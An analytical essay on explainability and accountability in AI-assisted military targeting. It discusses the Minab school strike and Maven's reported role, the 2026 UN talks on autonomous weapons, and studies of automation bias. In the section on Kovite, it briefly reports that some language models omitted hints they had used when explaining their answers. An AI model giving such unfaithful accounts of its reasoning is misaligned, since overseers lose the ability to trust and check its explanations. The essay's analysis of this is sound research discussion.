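Criminal courts rarely punish people for results they did not know about. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Less strict standards require only that the accused knew of a risk and accepted it. If nobody can say why the munition struck the truck, the commander can claim that the mistake was unforeseeable, and a prosecutor will struggle to disprove this.

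Opacity also makes causation harder to prove. If a gust of wind carries a missile into a block of flats, a court can still treat the person who fired it as the cause, because a reasonable person would have allowed for wind. When the reason for a misclassification is unknown, the court cannot tell whether a reasonable person would have allowed for it. The enemy may even have contributed by accident, for example by using camouflage that made the software misread a nearby civilian vehicle.

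Kwik and van Engers illustrate the problem of intent with an American case about financial markets. Michael Coscia used a trading program to place false orders that misled other traders. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked the programmers for that function. Intent would have been much harder to prove if the program had only been instructed to maximise profit and had learned the trick by itself. Similarly, a commander who does not know how a weapon works is harder to convict, so armies would have a reason to keep commanders ignorant.

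Explainable software would remove this excuse. But in a later publication, which the Asser Institute (2024) summarises, Kwik and van Engers discuss the possibility that a simpler, more explainable model makes more mistakes. An army using one might find it easier to assign blame for deaths but cause more of them. Rudin's evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy may be small for software that works on named inputs, but camera images are a harder case.

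One reply is that an unpredictable weapon is itself a foreseeable danger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents under the law of negligence, which requires a person to foresee the kind of harm but not the exact way it comes about. The commander could not have known that irrigation pipes would fool the software, but did know that it sometimes picks the wrong vehicle. A test report giving an error rate of one vehicle in fifty would establish that, even if no engineer could explain any of the errors. Responsibility of this kind therefore depends more on testing and predictability than on explanations.

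However, negligence is a civil claim that victims of war can seldom bring. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that neither international nor American law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians, and that military contractors are protected from liability for defective products. An error rate of one in fifty would not meet the International Criminal Court's standard, because the commander would expect most strikes to hit the right vehicle.

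Another reply is to hold the state responsible, which avoids the need to find a guilty individual. Kwik and van Engers note that a state that breaks IHL may be responsible under international law. Crootof objects that a genuine accident may not break any rule, so both the individual and the state may escape responsibility. The duty to take precautions narrows this gap because it covers carelessness as well as intentional wrongdoing. If someone could feasibly have checked the target and nobody did, that failure can itself be a breach. For the accidents that remain, Crootof proposes mechanisms that would compensate victims even if nobody had committed a crime.

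In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the British disarmament group Article 36 suggests a legal requirement that people be able to understand and explain how a weapon functions before armies use it. The rule would prohibit some systems and give reviewers a basis for scrutinising the others. Article 36 borrows the idea from civilian rules on automated data processing, which also require an explanation for people whom a system has harmed. Al-Rawi's family received no explanation, only a letter of condolence from the US Department of Defense that left out the circumstances of the strike.

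### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) records at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that was once part of the base. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a preliminary American inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that the weapon was a Tomahawk missile. As of June, the US government had admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

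The most widely reported cause is outdated intelligence. Satellite images the Washington Post analysed show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to its article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). US databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official explained that once analysts have entered a building as a possible target, nobody may review it again until someone considers striking it.

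The role of AI is disputed. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested which munitions to use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this shows that software selected the school, which was already in the database.

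Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab school strike, alongside the wrong classification of the site and the rush to produce targets. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account, which first appeared in Bloomberg. Former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people instead. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and its spokesperson added that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). The company could be right about who was responsible for those tasks even if officers relied on Maven too much.

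Accounts of the warnings also differ. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, which suggests that they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a claim by CNN's sources that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different people or different databases.

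Which account applies to the school affects both the remedy and who is responsible. If staff wrongly believed that the software checked the dates, they may have been badly trained, and the remedy would be better instructions or a new feature. If commanders saw an alert and approved the strike anyway, they could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and there would be no responsibility gap. A log of the alerts would largely settle which account is correct if it recorded who saw each one, when, and what they did next. Maven's contract and training manuals would show whether anyone had reason to expect it to catch old data.

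An explanation of the model's output might reveal none of this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software had given the building a priority score of 0.9 against an average of 0.1, and that a feature attribution credited 0.6 of the difference to the label "IRGC facility" and 0.2 to the base next door. The explanation could be perfectly faithful and the software could be working exactly as its designers intended. The label would still be wrong. An investigator who saw how much depended on one label might go and check it, so the explanation would have some use as a pointer. The error itself would be in other records:

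- the date of the images behind the original database entry
- the history of later reviews, or the lack of any
- the analyst's note from 2019, and the list of systems that could read it
- the alerts about old intelligence, and the response to each
- the names of those who approved the target, and the time they had to consider it.

The conclusion would change if Maven had analysed a recent image and labelled the school as a military building. A heatmap or a second run of the software might then help explain the misclassification. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this happened, because the Pentagon has not published the system's outputs.

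Errors of this kind are common without AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, and the Trump administration eliminated their positions. Crootof therefore argues that blaming the technology would distract from a flawed process for choosing targets. But that process includes the software, so an audit would have to determine whether Maven made suggestions too quickly for people to check a record that was at least ten years out of date.

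### What secrecy does to an outside audit

Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that US analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. Those stages indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. One US official said that a separate investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace this stage, but one of Cohen's sources said that the two could have run at the same time.

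The general submitted a first version of the report in April. It went to Central Command, whose strike was under examination, and Central Command held on to it. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account but did not get one. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

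Journalists and monitoring groups have nevertheless used commercial satellite images, videos and interviews to establish that the building was a school, roughly when it became one, and what hit it. They cannot see the database entry, the alerts or the approvals, so they depend on anonymous officials for information about them. Some of these officials may be protecting themselves or their departments, and readers cannot check one official's account against another's. Secrecy also makes it easier to dismiss the evidence that is public. President Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

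Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, since raw sensor data can reveal what a satellite can see and intercepted messages can expose a source. Those reasons apply less to when someone last reviewed a target or whether an alert appeared. The Pentagon could publish such facts and let the rest be examined by an inspector who has security clearance and reports to someone other than Central Command.

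## Do law and policy require weapons to be explainable?

International humanitarian law (IHL) does not mention explainability, so any duty under it to make weapons explainable has to be inferred from older rules, mainly those on reviewing new weapons and taking precautions in attack. Governments argued over such duties in September 2026 at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains machine-made transcripts of the talks.

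### Weapons review and precautions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The argument that this rule requires weapons to be explainable has three premises.

1. Reviewers must determine in which circumstances it would be unlawful to use the weapon.
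2. To do so, they must know how it will behave in those circumstances.
3. Testers cannot try trained software on every scene it may meet, so reviewers must also know what its outputs depend on.

Therefore, reviewers need an explanation of how the software works.

People who think predictability is enough reject premise 3. Suppose testers find that the munition in the truck example picks the wrong vehicle one time in fifty on roads like those where the army will use it. Reviewers can then approve, restrict or reject the weapon without knowing what causes the errors. But the roads must be similar enough. An error rate measured in a region without farms is a poor guide to performance on a road where trucks carry irrigation pipes. Reviewers who knew that the software responds to rows of long tubes would see the danger at once. They could also discover it by testing on farm roads, but only if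 someone thought to test there. An explanation is therefore useful evidence, but Article 36 requires a determination without specifying how reviewers must reach it.

Opacity also makes software updates harder to review. One draft at the Geneva talks asked states to review any modification with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon selects targets. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. An engineer who edits a targeting rule written by a person can see which targets the edit affects, but retraining a network on new images can change how it responds to quite different scenes, and the engineer has to test it again to detect those changes.

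Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the protocol, and the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. But Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

The duty to take precautions applies later, when someone plans or approves an attack. If a decision-support system displays an explanation and the officer has time to read it, ignoring it could breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It is harder to argue that the army should have bought software that produces explanations, because states usually take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, and those circumstances include the software the army already owns.

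A requirement that weapons be predictable is easier to derive. A delegate speaking for Utrecht University and an Asia-Pacific law institute called predictability an "implicit operational necessity" in the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. Commanders cannot weigh the expected civilian harm or take proper precautions unless they can foresee what an attack will do. Israel's delegate disputed even this requirement, saying that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not separately require that people can anticipate the weapon's effects.

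This disagreement matters less than it seems. If nobody can predict what a weapon will hit, an estimate from the available information is useless, and the rule against indiscriminate attacks would probably forbid using the weapon anyway. If the error rate is known, a commander would use the same figure under either reading. Neither reading requires anyone to know why the errors occur.

### One clause in the UN talks

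Supporters of explainability have therefore tried to write it into a new instrument. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements" of a possible instrument on what the convention's parties call lethal autonomous weapons systems. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the successive drafts. One clause appeared, disappeared and came back as follows:

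| Draft | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible |
| 18 December 2025 | No such clause |
| 7 July 2026 | All four properties again, in paragraph 39(c) |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | All four, without the qualifier "adequately" |
| 3 September 2026 | Reliable, predictable and traceable, but not explainable |
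| Final report, 4 September 2026 | None of the four |

The oldest version asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch asked delegates to restore these words, and argued that human control over force would not be meaningful without them.

The December draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS kept some related requirements: those responsible should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, testing and training should make its capabilities and limitations understood, and states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". But an interface can be easy to understand even when the software behind it is not. For example, a red box around a vehicle clearly shows the operator what the software has selected, but doesn't explain why.

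The July draft restored the four properties. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) works together with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and both put into practice the existing IHL rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But the clause would not have created a firm duty. It was governed by the verb "should", and Norway reminded the other delegations that the paragraph was expressly non-binding.

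Pakistan made the most detailed case for the clause on 2 September, and Brazil, Ireland, Norway and the ICRC endorsed it. Elsewhere, the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate argued that people can do this only if the weapon is predictable, meaning that its behaviour can be anticipated, and reliable, meaning that it behaves that way consistently. The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations after the event, and Pakistan said that both are impossible without traceability and explainability.

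The second half of this argument supports traceability more strongly than explainability. After the Minab school strike, for example, investigators mainly needed records of dates, alerts and approvals. Italy gave a different reason for keeping explainability. It said that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find and correct its biases. Heatmaps have already helped engineers find crude faults this way.

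### The objections to "explainable"

Many of the objectors said they did not know what the terms meant. Russia found the concepts unclear and did not see how they would be applied, though it offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates said that explainability, traceability and predictability had no agreed technical or legal definition. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because they are not terms of IHL and it was unclear what they would entail for a weapon's design.

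The British position is evidence of the confusion. The United Kingdom's delegate said that traceability means the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs. Because this is so close to explainability, the delegate proposed keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". Pakistan had just defended all four terms, saying that each served a distinct purpose. The next day, an academic from Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four, including explainability as "understanding inputs, outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition does not specify who must understand the system or how much they must understand.

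The US delegate objected that IHL contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and wanted each measure tied to an existing rule, such as distinction or proportionality. Ireland replied that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the convention's protocol on mines contains technical specifications that general IHL does not.

Ireland's example is a good answer to the American objection, but it also supports Russia's argument. The mines protocol says that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Engineers can lay a batch of mines and count the failures. They have no comparable test for whether a weapon is "explainable", since even the checks on explanation methods can give different results for different images. A clause that named particular checks or records would be easier to apply. For example, Utrecht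 University's delegate suggested that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them "recount and review" how a weapon functioned.

Several delegations accepted the idea but feared that it would set an impossible standard. France supported the four terms but wanted the word "adequately" in front of them, because total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning. The chair had removed "adequately" in August because some delegations found it ambiguous. Australia, Japan and Singapore also asked for it or a similar word. Turkey said that learning systems cannot guarantee predictability, so a literal reading of the clause would demand something that no complex system can provide. Norway thought that nobody reading the clause in good faith would take it to demand certainty, but it could accept a qualifier.

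China asked for the deletion of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" on grounds of sovereignty. Its delegate said that international rules should respect countries' different circumstances and military contexts, and should not interfere too deeply in their domestic affairs. Better definitions would not resolve this objection, because it concerns who may set requirements for a state's weapons. A more precise clause might even strengthen the objection by giving outsiders more to check.

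### The final report

By the next day the chair had removed "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the United States still preferred to delete the whole clause and said that keeping the concepts would take "quite a bit more work". Israel supported deletion and objected particularly to "traceable". Pakistan, Austria, Chile and Peru regretted the loss of "explainable" but were willing to work with what remained. Peru added that it would want "explainable" back if delegates considered further deletions from the clause.

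Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. Delegates settled the last wording in a smaller room after the chair had suspended the formal session, so the transcripts of the formal debates show who objected but not whose objection was decisive. The meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, but the meeting's report is dated Friday 4 September because the chair proposed to "stop the clock" that evening.

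A weaker idea survived. When in den Bosch presented the report to diplomats the following week, he said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Understanding a weapon's effects is closer to predictability than to explainability, since a well-tested error rate may be enough.

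Human Rights Watch notes that delegates also cut a reference to ethical considerations. Under the December draft, people were to give these "due regard" when assessing their legal obligations. Canada had objected that IHL does not require anyone to consider ethics when operating a weapon, and that the phrase introduced an undefined standard. An auditor who relied on the final report would therefore judge a strike by IHL alone, and would still have to decide what counts as "excessive" harm.

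Shortly before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate said that its elements create no new legal obligations and that nobody should read it as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. No delegation replied. The statement is Turkey's interpretation and not part of the agreed text, but as far as the drafts and debates indicate, nothing in the report clearly contradicts it. Earlier drafts only encouraged states to exchange practices on weapons review voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Under such rules, a state's own investigators could still examine a weapon's software, but investigators from the country where the weapon landed would have no right to see it.

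### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts could only recommend elements, and the convention's parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with them. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had prepared a draft mandate for negotiating a treaty. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), it provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a finished draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year earlier. Support for binding rules was growing. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

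The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. After an all-night session they adopted a weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account, which attributed the collapse to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and are to recommend whether the text should be binding.

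Explainability could therefore return in a later draft. On 2 September Ireland had asked delegates to keep the four concepts in the text so that "our successors can carry them forward". Those successors will now have to propose the words again, under a rule that lets any of the objectors block them. Specific duties, such as keeping logs, might be easier to get accepted than the words themselves, but Israel and China also opposed "traceable", and keeping logs is a form of traceability.

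### What armed forces ask of themselves

Some governments that resisted the clause have similar wording in their own policies. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already calls for explainable technology, so the American objection in Geneva was to an international standard without a basis in IHL. The United States was more cautious in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it drew up the same year for other states to endorse. The declaration calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel, but omits the words "explainable by", which appear in the corresponding phrase of the directive.

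NATO's 2021 AI strategy goes further, listing "explainability and traceability" among six principles of responsible use. Under the strategy, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The alliance kept the principles when it revised the strategy in 2024. NATO members still disagreed in Geneva, where Belgium, Italy and Norway defended all four terms, France and Turkey wanted to qualify them, and the United States asked to delete them.

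The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) avoids the word "explainable" and instead sets out a principle called "understanding". Under this principle, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must include mechanisms that make this possible. The United Kingdom took a consistent position in Geneva, where it proposed that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

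China has endorsed explainability for AI in general. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on developers to improve the "explainability and predictability" of AI and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. For weapons, however, a Chinese paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022 described an unacceptable autonomous system as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves through learning beyond what people expect. Only the last of these characteristics concerns how well people understand the weapon, and it is about predictability rather than explainability.

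The American, British and NATO texts leave much discretion to the armed forces that apply them. Words such as "appropriately" let a ministry decide how much understanding is enough, and the "relevant" people are normally its own engineers, reviewers and operators. An army could satisfy all three policies and still explain nothing to a foreign investigator or to the family of someone it killed. A government can also rewrite its own policy without asking anyone else. The policies assume that explanations will help the people who receive them, but the philosopher Nathan Wood opposes a general requirement of explainability.

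## Do explanations help people make better decisions about force?

People who use targeting software can be prone to accepting its output without enough scrutiny (automation bias) or to rejecting its output despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). A helpful explanation would reduce both mistakes by leading people to accept more of the good recommendations and fewer of the bad ones. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations help soldiers much in combat and argues that they may lead to more mistakes.

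Wood argues that many autonomous weapons contain no opaque AI, so there is nothing to explain. When a weapon operates without live supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. If someone is supervising, a short explanation will leave out things that matter, and a full one will take too long to read. Either kind may lead an army to believe that anyone can handle the system. Wood therefore argues that soldiers need long training with the particular system they will use, and that explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design systems and look for faults. Wood concludes that armies should not overrate explainable AI, but does not call for abandoning it.

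### Weapons without a supervisor

The point about simple weapons is correct. The operator of an anti-radiation missile needs to know when it will work and when it won't, and can learn this without studying its software. Wood extends the point to some opaque systems. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA competition, AI pilots outperformed human ones in several respects, though nobody could fully explain the AI pilots' manoeuvres. Wood thinks this matters little because software in a close fight between jets is unlikely to pick the wrong target. That reasoning doesn't apply to a drone that looks for vehicles or fuel tanks in a city. Wood's argument therefore means that fewer weapons need explaining, but drones like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia still do.

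Nobody can read an explanation while such a drone is flying alone, and Wood doubts that explanations would help much before the launch either. The software's output may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A list of everything that might influence it would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out combinations that turn out to matter.

This is a good objection to explaining every possible strike in advance, but a commander could still use a short general warning, such as that rows of long tubes raise the score. Wood accepts that knowing why a system makes certain decisions might help soldiers learn its limits faster, but thinks training can teach those limits anyway. Whether it can depends on whether the trainers have already come across them.

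Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their weapons to pass over some real targets rather than hit civilians. An army that does this needs explanations less, but an outside auditor would have to check that it does.

### Reasons in time to intervene

The case for explanations is stronger when a person can still stop the strike. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, compares overruling a machine to ignoring a car's navigation system, taking a route that seems better and ending up in a traffic jam. The driver assumed the system had bad information and had no way to check. Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and in the US Army Reserve, argues that people could better judge when to overrule a machine if it explained its recommendations.

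An explanation helps if the user can check it against something else. A driver who reads "accident ahead" can turn on the radio. An officer who reads "listed as a military site, last image from 2015" can ask for a newer image. But an officer who learns that the tubes on a truck raised its score, and has only the same blurred picture to look at, gains little from the explanation.

Sometimes a person can catch a system's mistake by checking independently, without an explanation from the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing further. The reviewer needs the video and enough time to watch it, but doesn't need to learn why the software made the mistake.

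Kovite adds that people are bad at explaining themselves. In one experiment, volunteers who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained that they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned the words. Kovite concludes that explainable software could be more open to correction than a soldier. But that would require faithful explanations, and some language models left out hints they had used, much as the volunteers left out the word pair.

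One of Kovite's cases suggests that a stated reason may not prevent a mistake. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a crew member asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person directing the crew from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite cites this as circular reasoning that a machine would be unlikely to repeat, but the crew had asked for a reason, and receiving one did not stop them from attacking.

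Wood also objects that explanations for supervisors can be too short or too long. A brief one can mislead, as the nearly identical heatmaps for "husky" and "flute" did, while a thorough one would list many factors and might require an engineer's training to understand, when the supervisor may have only seconds to read it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how much faster targeting has become. In the war on Iran, the Maven system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Earlier, twenty people in an American unit had used Maven to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which leaves fewer people to read explanations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported a similar complaint from critics at a Washington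 hearing in September 2026.

The time available varies widely, though. A ship's crew may have seconds to deal with an incoming missile, but the school in Minab had been in an American database for years. Commanders also choose how quickly to work through a list of buildings. Kahn and colleagues dispute even the best-known example of haste. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, giving operators longer explanations would not have fixed the problem, because the commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

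### How people treat advice that comes without reasons

Wood's claim that explanations create false confidence is psychological, so experiments can test it. Researchers first need to know how much people trust a machine that explains nothing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied this with a simulated drone mission.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw a series of eight aerial photographs, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. They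 could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The first experiment used students in a laboratory, and the second used American adults online.

| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed course on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
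| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. Students trusted a physical robot no more than a projected one, and online participants deferred to a plain machine with a text box nearly as often (65.1%) as to a talking humanoid (67.9%). People were somewhat less willing to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian.

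It made some sense for the online participants to defer to the robot, because they believed it was better at the task. They rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. But they had almost no grounds for this belief, and how often the robot disagreed was a clue that it was false. The students were right in 72% of trials, so a perfect adviser would have disagreed with them in only about 28%, but the robot disagreed in half. The clue was hard to use, however, because nobody told the participants their own scores.

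The result is probably too pessimistic about real targeting, because the participants could not look at the symbol again and the robot was their only source of further information. An officer with live video can check the footage. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to military procedures and recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to a military one. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answer in 23% of those rounds.

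People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after seeing the algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's model put their chance of switching at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence. A short explanation might put an officer in the same position, with enough knowledge to feel informed but not enough to see the gaps, though the experiment did not test that. The experiment also counted switches to the right answer, so it measured how much people relied on the advice, not how often the advice misled them.

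Three years after the original survey, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, while civilians did so 9.0% of the time. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

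This is some of the best evidence on military users, and it is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77% of their practice identifications right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part of this, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and AI became much more familiar between the surveys in 2022 and 2025.

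Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. The number of rounds behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start, and keeping the original answer did not mean rejecting advice.

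One result supports Wood's view that soldiers should know a system's record. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets took the adviser's record into account without needing an explanation of its individual outputs. But they had to take that record on trust. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and an army that overstated its test results could mislead its own officers in the same way.

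### What explanations add

None of these experiments gave participants reasons for the advice. Civilian studies that did so have found effects in both directions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, right or wrong, which is the false confidence Wood predicts.

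In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI system's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested answer easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference.

The two findings are compatible if people use an explanation to check a machine only when checking is worth the effort, and otherwise take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. A link to the latest satellite image is like the helpful maze explanation because an officer can open it and look. A bar chart of feature contributions takes longer to interpret and doesn't point to anything the officer can verify. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other research, writing that the most effective designs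 encourage people to verify outputs independently. They also write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

Another approach is to change when people see the machine's recommendation. An army could, for instance, make officers deliberate first, or show the recommendation only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think harder while planning healthy meals reduced overtrust. But the participants in the drone experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still changed it when the robot's answer was different.

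Solving mazes and planning meals are very different from making targeting decisions. Researchers could test the effect of explanations more directly by giving serving officers realistic recommendations, some right and some wrong, and showing reasons to only half of the officers. They would also have to measure how many good recommendations the officers rejected, since explanations that made officers suspicious of every recommendation would reduce automation bias too.

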